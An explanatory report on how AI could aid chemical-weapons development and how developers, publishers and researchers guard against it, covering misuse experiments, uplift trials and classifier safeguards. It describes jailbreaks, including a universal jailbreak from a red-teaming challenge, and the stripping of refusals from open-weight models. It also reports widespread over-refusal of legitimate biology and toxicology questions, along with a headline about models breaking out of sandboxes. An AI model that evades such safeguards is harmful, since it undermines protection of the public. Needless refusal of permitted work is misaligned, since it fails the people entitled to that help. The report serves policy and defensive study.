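# Preventing AI-Enabled Chemical Weapons: Self-Regulation by AI Developers, Publishers and Researchers

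## Where could AI matter in making a chemical weapon, and who could put safeguards in place?

A chemical weapon is a toxic chemical made, kept or used to kill or injure through its effect on living bodies. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), a treaty with 193 member states, has banned such weapons since 1997, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements it. By August 2024, the states that had declared stockpiles had destroyed all of them (Heydenrych, *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons*). The remaining worry is new weapons. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* lists three possible sources: state programmes, terrorist or other criminal groups, and individuals acting alone.

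AI could matter in making a chemical weapon because much of the work is ordinary chemistry. Chemists use AI to predict how molecules will behave, design new ones and work out how to make them, and the same abilities could help someone who wants to cause harm. Arms control specialists call such knowledge, data and tools "dual use" because they can be used for both peaceful and harmful purposes.

The CWC lists toxic chemicals and their precursors (the chemicals that react to form them) in three schedules. Member states must declare certain activities that involve these scheduled chemicals and admit inspectors. Schedule 1 covers chemical weapons and closely related chemicals, Schedule 2 covers chemicals that industry uses on a small scale, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, as India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention explains in its *Introduction*.

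The legal definition of a chemical weapon extends well beyond the treaty's lists of scheduled chemicals. Under the general purpose criterion in Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any toxic chemical or precursor is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as farming, medicine or research, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Chlorine is not on any schedule and is widely used in industry, but it becomes a chemical weapon when someone uses it to hurt people. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* summarises the criterion as intent. This makes safeguards harder to design, because a program can check a molecule against a list but cannot tell from the molecule what the user intends to do with it.

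### From intention to weapon

Somebody who wants a chemical weapon has to choose an agent (the toxic chemical itself), plan its synthesis, obtain the materials, make the agent and deliver it. Software can contribute most to the first two steps, which mostly involve information. It can also advise on the other steps, but those require substances, equipment and skill.

Two kinds of AI are relevant to choosing a chemical agent. A property predictor learns from molecules that chemists have already measured, then estimates from another molecule's structure whether it dissolves, how easily it evaporates and how poisonous it is. Its main peaceful use is safety screening, which these tools do well. A working group of 15 experts advised the OPCW on AI during 2025. Its final report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cites a system that reached 87% balanced accuracy (the average of its success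 rates on hazardous and harmless chemicals) over nine kinds of toxicity test and 190,000 chemicals. The animal tests were reproducible only 81% of the time. A manufacturer with such a tool can drop a dangerous product early and test on far fewer animals.

A generative molecular model designs new molecules to have properties the user chooses. Pharmaceutical companies use these models to find candidates for medicines. In 2022, researchers showed in a computer experiment that one such model would also design highly toxic molecules.

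A new chemical agent may be less useful to an attacker than it sounds. In the chemical weapons section of *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament*, a compendium by Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues (2025), Marc-Michael Blum argues that groups with little money and a need for secrecy are unlikely to develop a new agent, because they would then have to produce and test it, and the known ones are toxic enough. States can hide a programme more easily and may want something new. Blum also points out that the states with chemical arsenals in the Cold War made fewer than ten agents in significant quantities. Many substances are poisonous, so toxicity alone evidently does not make a usable weapon, and predicting toxicity with a model is only part of finding one.

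Planning a synthesis means finding a chain of reactions that leads from available materials to the target. A retrosynthesis tool works backwards from the target molecule, breaking it down into simpler ones until it reaches possible starting materials. Current tools learn the rules of chemical reactions from large collections of experimental data and can propose routes with several steps. A chemist might use one to find a shorter route to a drug. The OPCW group concluded that these tools lower the technical barriers to planning and cut the time it takes. Heydenrych notes that somebody with expertise still has to check the proposed routes.

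General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents, handle many kinds of task and can therefore help at any stage. The OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting of the Scientific Advisory Board's Temporary Working Group* (2025) includes a peaceful example. At that meeting, in September 2025, Luke Rogers of the American company On Demand Pharmaceuticals described a chatbot that staff can ask where a drug is made and how many suppliers it has, which helps them anticipate shortages. For weapons, the concern is that these models give a novice relevant information faster, and in a more usable form, than an internet search would. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this as something the models can already do. Agents can also pursue a goal over many steps, which lets one system coordinate work that used to require several tools and a person to connect them.

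Software makes the least difference at the stage of obtaining materials. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025), a review of AI in chemistry, lists the need for specialised equipment and scarce or regulated reagents among the practical limits on misuse. Some of these limits are backed by national laws. In the United Kingdom, for instance, nobody may possess a Schedule 1 chemical without a licence, according to the University of Cambridge's guidance for its chemists, *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*.

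Making the agent requires tacit knowledge, the practical laboratory skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. It includes small habits that chemists pass on by word of mouth and often consider too trivial to record. The same review ranks tacit knowledge as the most important obstacle because textbooks and datasets do not fully contain it.

It is disputed how much the need for tacit knowledge hinders an attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that general-purpose models can supply some kinds of tacit knowledge and troubleshoot over live video and audio. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) goes further, arguing that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security. The paper is about biology, but one of its cases is an extremist who carried out complex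 chemical syntheses to build an explosive. This case shows that a determined person can sometimes succeed, but it is weak evidence for any estimate about chemical weapons because it doesn't show how often others try and fail, and it involves an explosive rather than a nerve agent.

Automated laboratories could also weaken the same barrier, because machines do the handwork. In a cloud laboratory, customers order experiments over the internet, and the operator's robots and staff handle the materials. In a self-driving laboratory, software also decides which experiment to run next. Researchers use both to speed up the search for new drugs and materials. The research organisation RAND counted 15 organisations that run cloud laboratories, according to the OPCW group.

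In September 2025 the group's members judged the immediate risk from such automation to be limited, because synthesising and handling toxic chemicals still required a great deal of human work and expertise. But they also considered Rogers's company, whose small automated units had helped to deliver about 12,000 doses of seven medicines in a six-month pilot, and whose software can guide non-experts through a synthesis step by step. According to the OPCW's summary, they then discussed dual use and noted that the tool makes synthesis more approachable but that experts must still design the process first. In the final report of March 2026 they were a little more wary, warning that less dependence on human skill could change the signs by which inspectors recognise weapons work.

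Delivering a chemical agent is a separate problem from making it. An article from NDU Press (2018), the publisher of the US National Defense University, distinguishes a harmful agent from a weapon, which combines the agent with a means of delivery. Blum adds that an organisation can succeed at the chemistry and still fail to use the result to any effect. AI might give advice on delivery too, but an attacker would still have to carry out every physical task.

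### Who controls what

Different groups could put different safeguards in place. Developers of general-purpose models decide what goes into the training data and which requests the model should decline. While a model runs on their own servers, they also decide who gets an account and what records to keep. They can add a classifier, a model that flags disallowed requests or answers so that the company can block or review them. This can lead to over-refusal, the blocking of legitimate requests. Over-refusal is hard to avoid in chemistry because a farmer, a toxicologist and an attacker may all have reason to ask about the same thing, and the system cannot reliably distinguish between them. Developers give up most of this control when they release an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

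Suppliers of specialised chemistry software vary much more. The OPCW group found cloud services, programs that companies install on their own premises, open-source tools that run on a private computer, and tools inside larger laboratory systems. A supplier's control depends on which of these it offers. A vendor with a cloud service can screen the molecules that users submit and insist on vetted access, which means giving sensitive capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. A vendor whose software runs on the customer's premises can set contract terms and choose which features to include. Open-source developers choose what to release but have little control afterwards. The group found that some suppliers do little or nothing to check their users. Operators of cloud laboratories are in an unusually strong position because they can refuse an order before a design is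 made into a physical substance.

Dataset maintainers hold the data that the models learn from, mainly records of reactions and measurements of toxicity and other properties. They decide who may download which records and on what terms. They can therefore influence what a model learns before anyone builds it, but only through data that nobody has yet copied elsewhere.

Journals and conferences decide whether to publish a paper and what must come with it. An editor can ask an author to describe a risky method in less detail, or to share code and data on request instead of posting them publicly. By then the research is done, and the author may have already posted it online.

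Individual researchers make the earliest decisions, mostly on their own judgement. They choose which model to build, what to train it on, and whether to release it. For codes of conduct and discussion, they can draw on the Hague Ethical Guidelines, which an international group of chemists wrote with the CWC in mind.

Governments and the companies that make and sell chemicals control the substances themselves. Software safeguards can therefore fail without anyone getting a weapon. Even a perfect software safeguard would not stop someone who already has the knowledge and needs only the materials.

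### Self-regulation and safety by design

Self-regulation means rules that companies, publishers or professions set for themselves without being legally required to. For example, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others work out common safety practices and share information, including on chemical risks, through the Frontier Model Forum. Safety by design means building safeguards into a tool from the start instead of adding them after release. A vendor does this if the first version of its retrosynthesis tool includes user checks and a screening filter.

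Self-regulation concerns who makes the rule, while safety by design concerns when the safeguard is added. A government could therefore require safety by design by law, and a company could regulate itself only by adding safeguards late. Timing matters most for tools that people download, because the author cannot force a later fix onto copies people already have.

The clearest statement linking self-regulation to the CWC comes from the OPCW working group's meeting of 16–18 September 2025. One of its four subgroups discussed short-term recommendations for the responsible use of AI in chemistry, including making developers of chemical AI aware of obligations under the CWC and promoting "self-regulation and a safety-by-design approach" by engaging with academia, industry and publishers. The subgroup also considered how to adapt or extend industry self-regulation under the treaty's framework to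 limit high-risk uses of AI, and generative models in particular. Its members evidently saw voluntary rules as a supplement to the CWC, not a substitute for it.

These proposals came from advisers and do not bind any state or company. The subgroup did not define either phrase, so a vendor that wants to comply has no standard to meet. Neither phrase appears in the 16 recommendations in the group's final report. The closest recommendation is that the OPCW make vendors aware of the risks and promote "active governance approaches".

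## How much does AI help someone who wants a chemical weapon?

The best-known evidence comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small North Carolina company that uses AI to look for medicines for rare diseases. In 2020, a Swiss security conference invited the company to explain how somebody might misuse such software. The company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, decided to find out by trying to misuse its own generative molecular model. They published the result in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022 with Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi.

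The company's software normally avoids molecules it predicts to be toxic. For the experiment, the team made it favour toxicity instead and look for molecules similar to a known nerve agent. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the software proposed 40,000 molecules in less than six hours on a 2015 computer. Some were known chemical weapons, including the nerve agent itself, although the team had not entered its exact structure. Many others were new, and the software predicted that a good number of these would be more toxic than the nerve agent.

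The team did not narrow the list further or make or test any of the molecules, so 40,000 is a count of predictions. Some of those predictions are probably wrong, and more of them than the software's usual error rate would suggest, because a search for the highest scores also collects molecules whose toxicity the software overestimates. The experiment also did not show whether anyone could make the new molecules, or whether they would stay stable long enough to store and use. The best reason to take the rest of the list seriously is that the software also generated agents that chemists already knew to be deadly.

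The final report of the OPCW working group on AI treats the experiment as a sign that such models can reduce the expertise needed to explore hazardous molecules. That claim goes further than the experiment, which was run by professional drug designers using their own company's software. They showed that an expert can make the switch with little time and money, which is worrying in itself, but a novice might have failed.

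King's College London, in *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), called the paper a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to find drugs. Chris von Csefalvay, in *A different shade of grey* (2022), replied that the world already has enough chemical warfare agents without AI inventing more. Both may be right. The experiment revealed a missing safeguard, because nothing in the software or the public data stopped the team. But if Blum is right that small groups have little reason to want a new agent, a list of new ones would mainly interest a state.

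### Planning the synthesis

An attacker who settles for a known agent still needs a way to make it, and retrosynthesis tools could help find one. The OPCW's *Summary of the Second Meeting* (2025) reports that some members of the OPCW group reviewed the publicly available tools in June 2025 and found that they typically lead users to routes chemists have already published. Finding a new route, especially to a complicated molecule, takes more sophisticated software, and judging whether it would work takes deep human expertise. Users must also enter the exact structure of the target, so the tools are no use to someone who does not yet know what to make.

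A generative model could in principle supply the target molecule. The members noted, however, that these models propose such large and vague sets of variants of known agents that it is extremely difficult to decide which ones matter. They were thinking of defenders, who have limited resources and must guess which threats to prepare for. An attacker with the same list would have the same problem and usually fewer chemists to work on it. Both would need experiments to confirm the software's predictions. The members saw this need as a limit on the technology and as a point at which authorities might notice the work.

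The public tools mostly return published routes, which is only partly reassuring. These tools add little for a trained chemist with access to a good library. Someone with less training may gain more, since they would otherwise have to find, understand and compare the papers themselves. At the same June meeting, another part of the group listed easy access to AI help with planning illicit syntheses among its growing concerns.

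Very little of this evidence comes from a laboratory. The group heard some in September 2025 from Mariella Steinöcker, who had recently completed a master's thesis at the Vienna University of Technology in cooperation with the Austrian Armed Forces. She wanted to know what a non-state group could produce with AI tools and a simple laboratory. According to the OPCW summary of the meeting, she used six retrosynthesis tools to find routes to two precursors of recently scheduled chemicals, and got 34 routes. She rated them for feasibility, safety, cost and required skill. Many involved hazardous substances, and several looked manageable on paper for someone with basic laboratory skills.

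Steinöcker then tried four of the routes. Some reactions gave the intended product, but others failed because the results could not be reproduced, the technical standard was too low, or the software's suggestion was wrong. She concluded that problems with purity, reproducibility and equipment still limit how much the tools help a user, but that the tools are getting better and easier to obtain, which lowers the barriers to misuse.

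Four attempts are too few to establish a success rate. The test was also fairly easy, because Steinöcker deliberately chose small molecules that are comparatively simple to make, and they were precursors, not finished agents. It is hard to tell how much the AI contributed without knowing how well an ordinary literature search would have done. Still, the thesis is valuable because it includes laboratory tests. Some of the selected routes did not work, even with easy targets and a trained chemist.

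### What general-purpose models know

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, compared them with human scientists for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The institute used more than 280 open-ended chemistry questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique, and a similar set for biology. People with PhDs or comparable professional experience scored 48% on the chemistry questions. Models first overtook the experts in biology, in early 2024, and by 2025 the best models scored about 60% higher than the biologists. In chemistry, their lead was smaller but growing quickly.

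Some of the questions are about troubleshooting experiments, a skill close to the tacit knowledge that supposedly protects against misuse. Human experts scored 38% on the chemistry part. The first model to beat the experts at troubleshooting appeared in mid-2024, and by the time of the report every frontier model the institute tested could do so. In mid-2025, models also began to outperform experts on questions that include photographs of laboratory work, which matters because a novice may not know how to describe what has gone wrong.

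These results are impressive, and they cover only models released up to October 2025, so today's models should do at least as well. But the institute's most striking results on how much models help people come from biology. Non-experts who used a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virus experiment, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. The report has no equivalent figure for chemistry. Good advice in biology might carry over to chemistry, but chemistry uses different equipment and its procedures fail in different ways, so this needs testing.

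AI developers often assess their own models with a simpler test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. It is a public set of multiple-choice questions, 408 of which concern chemistry. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports a chemistry score of 71% for that model, compared with 66% and 63% for two earlier ones. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports scores between 64.6% and 76.5% for four open-weight models.

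Each question has four options, so guessing would give a score of about 25%. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score *s* is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so *k* = (*s* − 0.25)/0.75. On this simple assumption, a score of 71% corresponds to knowing about 61% of the answers. With only 408 questions, the margin of error is roughly four percentage points either way, so a difference of a few points between two models may be due to chance.

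The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a common way of running the test, in which evaluators compare how probable the model considers each of the four options and count the most probable one as its choice, without having it write an answer. This measures whether a model can recognise a correct statement. A person trying to make a weapon has no list of options to choose from and needs help with a long series of decisions, where one mistake can ruin the whole effort. Beam's developers caution that higher accuracy does not by itself demonstrate operational capability. Since the questions are public, some may also be in a model's training data.

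A low score on the benchmark is more informative than a high one, because a model that cannot recognise basic facts about hazardous chemistry is unlikely to guide anybody through it. The benchmark can also help developers check whether an attempt to remove such knowledge has worked. But governments cannot use it to estimate how many more people could make a chemical weapon, because it does not test people using the model or compare the model's help with what they could have found online.

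### A trial with people

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do with a model than without it. Most published trials of uplift concern biology, but one has a chemical part. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) worked with the consultancy Nemesys Insights to test an unreleased model at Amazon. The trial covered the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) domains.

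The chemical part had 137 participants. All had taken at least one college course in chemistry or a related subject, but none had completed a degree in it. Each wrote a plan for a fictional chemical attack, 45 with the model's help and 92 with only ordinary internet search. On a second day, 45 of the 92 revised their plans with the model's help. Technical experts then rated the science, and specialists in terrorism and organised crime rated the practical side, such as whether the police would intervene. Neither group knew which plans involved AI.

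The researchers counted an improvement as material uplift only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the rating scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised one. The chemical plans did not meet this standard. The model produced no measurable technical improvement, though revised plans did improve on the practical side and came close to the threshold. Only the radiological part of the trial showed material uplift.

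The experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical cases, compared with 19% of the biological ones. Yet its users did not produce technically better plans than people with a search engine. Gupta and colleagues conclude that expert-level instruction is no longer a good indicator of uplift. This is the strongest reason to be careful with the test scores, because if good explanations did not improve the plans, a high mark on multiple-choice questions is very weak evidence of uplift.

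The trial does not prove that AI gives no help with chemical weapons. With groups of this size and such a strict standard, a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed. The experts also put the average chance that a chemical plan made with the model would cause mass casualties at 11%, above the threshold the researchers had derived from past attacks. However, nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day may have come from having another day to think.

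A more basic limit is that the participants only wrote plans. Nobody tried to carry one out, so the trial could not measure how well a novice with a chatbot would do with real equipment. A trial with harmless reactions of similar difficulty would come closer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes thorough studies of weapons development as rare, expensive and subject to legal and ethical constraints. It adds that chemical evaluations have received less attention than biological ones, and that evaluators usually test one tool at a time although an attacker could combine several. The report therefore considers it unclear whether existing tests overstate or understate the risk.

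### Cases of actual misuse

Court cases and police investigations also provide evidence, but the closest examples do not involve the kind of chemical weapon that the trial participants had to plan. In *Gates v. OpenAI*, filed in a California court in November 2026, a man alleges that his wife planned to poison him with the help of ChatGPT. Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* reports that prosecutors charged her with attempted murder in 2025 but dropped the case for lack of evidence. OpenAI said that it had banned the user and given information to the police. No court has established that the allegations are true. If they are, the case would show that a chatbot failed to recognise harmful intent, which is relevant to safeguards, but poisoning one person at home does not require the production and delivery that make a mass-casualty weapon difficult.

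The other examples are bombings rather than chemical attacks. American federal authorities said in June 2025 that two men suspected of an attack on a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, had used an AI chat program to help plan it, according to NBC Los Angeles' *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025). Officials had said something similar in January about a soldier who blew up a vehicle in Las Vegas. Both cases show that some people planning violence ask chatbots technical questions. They don't show whether the answers made a difference, since information about explosives was available long before chatbots, and investigators can rarely find out what an attacker would have managed without AI.

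The small number of known cases is weak evidence for or against the view that AI helps. Serious attempts at chemical weapons were rare before AI, so even if they doubled, it might take years to notice. Companies and police also have reasons to keep some attempts secret.

### How large is the risk?

In *The Sarin shortcut*, Ash Jogalekar (2025) argues that access to controlled precursors has been the main obstacle for an individual who wants a nerve agent. If software can identify alternatives that are not on any control list, then information weakens an obstacle that seemed purely physical. This is a better argument that the barriers are falling than the mere fact that chatbots know chemistry. Jogalekar thinks general-purpose models add to the problem because they let people without programming skills use chemical software in plain language, and because many innocent-looking questions can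 add up to a dangerous answer.

Jogalekar thinks that AI makes the manufacture and use of nerve agents "marginally but consequentially more probable". He accepts that it may not lead to a spread of home laboratories, but argues that even a few additional successes could do great damage. The OPCW group takes the possibility of unlisted precursors seriously enough to suggest that the OPCW use the same kind of software to find gaps in its own monitoring. It also warns that a person who combined planning software with a remote laboratory might never handle the precursors, so monitoring purchases would give authorities incomplete information.

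Jogalekar's argument assumes that the software is good at exactly what the OPCW group found hard. A route that avoids the controlled chemicals is likely to be unusual, and the public tools were weakest on unusual routes, where users also most needed expert judgement. Steinöcker's failed reactions support the same conclusion. This may change as the software improves, and a capable chemist could already make better use of its suggestions than a beginner.

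Commenting on the 2022 experiment in Scientific American, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, said that past weapons programmes had repeatedly found that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice. If materials and laboratory work decide the outcome, faster planning makes little difference. She also thought it could be premature to restrict drug-discovery software without evidence that it would help to produce weapons. Elana Fertig, a specialist in quantitative sciences at Johns Hopkins University, partly disagreed. She thought AI could still accelerate the process because it can propose hazardous substances quickly.

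Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument seems strongest on materials, which no chatbot can supply. It is weaker on skill, because the failures of earlier programmes predate AI models that answer troubleshooting questions better than most experts. Such advice does not replace practice, but it may reduce the number of failures while someone is acquiring the skill. Nobody has yet measured how much it does so in chemistry.

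Even if AI lowers the barriers in both fields, a safety team with limited time might reasonably start with biology, because the worst biological attack could be much worse than the worst chemical one. An infectious agent can spread far beyond the people an attacker reaches, whereas a chemical injures only those who come into contact with it, and harming more people takes more of it. But this does not show that the chemical risk is small. Chemistry has produced few alarming results partly because so little testing has been done. In the Amazon trial, the model's chemical instruction earned far better ratings than its biological instruction.

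Part of the disagreement is about who receives the help. A novice needs AI to make up for years of missing practice, and there is no good evidence that it can do this for a chemical weapon. People with chemical training are far fewer, but they start much closer to success. They may need only a quicker search, a second opinion on a route, or advice when a reaction fails, and current models can plausibly provide all of these.

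The case for a safeguard depends heavily on how much it burdens legitimate users. Blocking direct requests for help with known chemical weapons inconveniences almost nobody, so it is worthwhile even if the risk is small. Widespread over-refusal would burden many of these users every day, and the present evidence is too thin to justify that.

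## How do developers of general-purpose AI models withhold help with chemical weapons?

A company that runs a general-purpose model on its own servers can use several safeguards to keep users from getting dangerous answers. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot how a highly toxic pesticide damages the nervous system. The person may be a toxicologist, a teacher, a farmer with a sick worker, or a poisoner. The company's usage policy covers the request, the company has trained the model to decline some such requests, and classifiers screen both the question and the answer. The company may place fewer restrictions on users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

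### Usage policy and refusal training

A usage policy lists the purposes for which customers may not use a model. On its own, it stops only people who care about breaking the terms, but it gives the company grounds to close an account and sets out what the other safeguards have to enforce. When OpenAI defended its agreement with the US Department of Defense in early 2026, it criticised other AI companies for relying on usage policies as their primary safeguard in national security work, according to Cyber Daily's *5 years of experience required* (2026).

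Developers use refusal training to make the model itself decline requests for help with chemical weapons. The Frontier Model Forum describes the usual methods in a brief on biological misuse, and they are the same for chemistry. Developers write examples of good responses, including refusals to explain how to make a weapon, and train the model to imitate them. They also ask people to compare pairs of answers, then reward the model for giving the kind people prefer. Some companies have another AI model make these comparisons according to written principles. Developers also collect jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer what it should refuse, and train the model to resist them.

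This training changes what the model tends to say but leaves its knowledge of chemistry in place. A jailbreak can therefore still extract that knowledge, and anyone who can retrain an open-weight model can remove the refusals. Training on many refusals about poisons could also unintentionally teach the model to avoid the whole subject, which would leave the farmer without help.

The pesticide question shows why a plain choice between answering and refusing works badly. OpenAI introduced a method it calls "safe-completions" with GPT-5 in 2025. It trains the model to judge whether its answer would be safe, whereas older methods mainly trained models to judge the request. Such a model can explain the symptoms and tell the farmer to call a doctor, while leaving out details that would mostly help a poisoner. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, handles unsafe requests better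 than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also refuses fewer harmless ones. Improvement on both measures is encouraging because a developer can easily improve one by letting the other get worse. But the comparison covers many kinds of harmful requests, and chemistry may not have improved as much as the rest.

Newer models do not always refuse more reliably. Anthropic offers its most capable model as Claude Fable, which anyone can use, and as Claude Mythos, which has looser safeguards and is for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 reports that Mythos gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Safety instructions that Anthropic adds to every conversation on its website improved the results. A company that relied on refusal training alone might therefore release a new model that refuses harmful requests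 less reliably than the last one.

### Classifiers on questions and answers

Classifiers are separate from the main model, so they can block a harmful answer even if a user gets the main model to produce one. An input classifier checks the question, and an output classifier checks the answer. The simplest versions search for keywords. Better ones are language models that estimate the probability that a text contains harmful material, and the company chooses the cutoff above which the system blocks the exchange. A lower cutoff blocks more dangerous exchanges but also more harmless ones.

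Anthropic trains its classifiers using a "constitution", a set of written rules about which content to allow and which to restrict. To change what a classifier blocks, the company rewrites the rules, produces new training examples from them and retrains the classifier. The company can add a new danger or an exception more quickly this way than if people had to label every example by hand. The rules must be written well, because a classifier can apply a bad rule consistently.

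The best public measurements of such a system are from early 2025, in *Constitutional Classifiers* by Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues at Anthropic. The company tested its system with 10,000 artificially generated jailbreak attempts. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

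Automated attacks are probably weaker than those of a determined person, so Anthropic also invited the public to spend a week in February 2025 trying to get the system to answer questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held about 300,000 conversations with the model. The classifiers made the task much harder, but four people still got through all eight levels, and one of them found a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on nearly all forbidden questions.

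Anthropic presented a successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). It runs a first check that needs little computing on all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. It refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and used about one-fortieth as much computing as a system that applied a strong classifier to every exchange. If checks need this little computing, their expense is a weak reason for a company to go without them.

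Even a very low error rate produces many false alarms when real attempts are rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 is a genuine attempt to get help with a weapon, and a classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.4% of the rest. Out of ten million requests, it would catch 95 of the 100 genuine attempts and flag about 40,000 innocent requests, so only about one flagged request in 420 would be genuine. If it wrongly flagged only 0.05%, about one in 54 would be genuine. The one-in-100,000 figure is a guess because the true share is unknown, but for any plausible share, most of the people a classifier stops have done nothing wrong.

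This is a good argument for a mild response to a flag. When a classifier flags a request to Fable, the system passes it to an older or less capable Claude model and tells the user. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, the classifiers covered biology and chemistry together, and the substitute was Claude Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). Opus 5 later replaced it for biology. So the person with the pesticide question would probably still get an answer, though perhaps not the best one available.

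In July 2026, Anthropic said that it treats Opus 5, the substitute model, as able to help people make known chemical and biological weapons, and that it applies safeguards to match. The switch therefore mainly withholds the newer model's additional expertise. Preventing help with a known nerve agent still depends on Opus 5's own safeguards.

Anthropic reported that more than 1,000 hours of testing had not produced a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. This doesn't rule out narrower jailbreaks that work on a few questions, and a would-be poisoner may need only a few answers. The company has also published much more about how often Fable's classifiers interrupt people than about how often they catch something dangerous. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the reduction in interruptions as a percentage, but says only that the revised classifier still "generally" reacts to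 harmful and dual-use content. Outsiders need both figures, because a classifier that never blocked anything would cause no interruptions but would miss every attack.

A classifier that checks only one conversation may miss a question that is suspicious only in light of the user's earlier ones, so companies also monitor accounts over time. A classifier also cannot determine intent, on which the general purpose criterion depends, so it can only recognise subjects and kinds of detail for which the risk seems too high.

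### What over-refusal costs

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, reasoning that refining the classifier first would have delayed the model for everybody by weeks or months. The company said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that its safeguards as a whole triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The burden fell unevenly, since biologists would have run into the biology safeguards all day while most programmers and accountants would rarely have noticed them. The blogger thezvi complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a comically broad range of biology questions set them off.

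In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the classifier, which cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5.2, released in November, had about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If the two reductions compound, about one in eleven of the original interruptions remains, though this is a rough estimate because Anthropic measured them on different versions and perhaps on different kinds of use. Still, Anthropic could evidently avoid much of the original over-refusal once it had time to work on it.

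Teachers and doctors should benefit most from the change. Anthropic says that users will see far fewer interruptions when they interpret laboratory results, ask about symptoms or learn about biology. A chemistry teacher's ordinary questions about acids or reaction rates have even less to do with weapons. A lesson on the history of chemical warfare is closer to what a classifier is meant to block, and the classifier may still not reliably distinguish suitable teaching material from dangerous detail.

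Toxicologists gained much less, because in August Anthropic still counted toxicology as dual use, along with virology and molecular design, and sent such requests to the weaker model. The company acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development. It calls these "biology" safeguards, but many chemists routinely work in toxicology and molecular design. A toxicologist who wants to know why a solvent damages the liver may need the strongest model because the question is hard.

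Anthropic illustrates the difficulty with captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. Someone who read their questions without knowing the purpose might have thought they were working on a poison. Chemistry has many such cases, because the dose often determines whether a substance heals or harms.

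Blocking legitimate questions can also make people less safe. A farmer who cannot get clear advice about a poisoned worker loses time, and a factory chemist may miss a warning about a dangerous process. Some professionals will switch to a model with weaker safeguards, where the first company can neither help them nor notice misuse. Nobody seems to have measured how often any of this happens in chemistry. Companies count the requests they block, which is easy, but they would have to follow up with users to find out what those blocks prevented.

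### Vetted access for professionals

Companies mainly use vetted access to serve people whose work requires dual-use help. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to Claude models with safeguards that permit more biology-related work. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations with beneficial projects in biomedical research can apply for Mythos through this programme, which the company recently expanded.

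This arrangement suits pharmaceutical companies well but other chemists less so, because neither programme is designed for pesticide research, industrial safety or teaching. A school is unlikely to apply for special access so that one teacher can prepare a lesson, and a toxicologist at a small consultancy may find the paperwork excessive. Anyone setting up a comparable programme for chemistry would need to decide which employers qualify, which credentials to accept and which requests to refuse no matter who makes them.

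According to the Frontier Model Forum, identity checks take time, raise privacy concerns and exclude legitimate users who wish to remain anonymous, and criminals can use stolen identities. Some companies also block countries under international sanctions, but a list of sanctioned countries is a poor guide to who is dangerous. Vetting establishes only who someone is and where they work, so a qualified chemist with bad intentions would pass, and could make better use of the model's help than a novice.

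That is a reason to keep some safeguards for vetted users too. Very few legitimate projects require help with making a recognised nerve agent, and most of those, such as developing medical countermeasures, take place in a few specialised laboratories. A company could refuse such help to everyone else without harming research much.

### When stronger safeguards are due

Strict classifiers and identity checks are a burden, so companies do not apply them to every model. The largest developers publish frameworks that describe, in advance, how dangerous a model's capabilities must be before it needs additional protection. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, observed that companies were converging on "non-expert uplift" as the critical point for biology. A model provides this uplift when it gives people without specialist training the knowledge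 and troubleshooting help they would otherwise lack. Companies have largely applied the same idea to chemistry.

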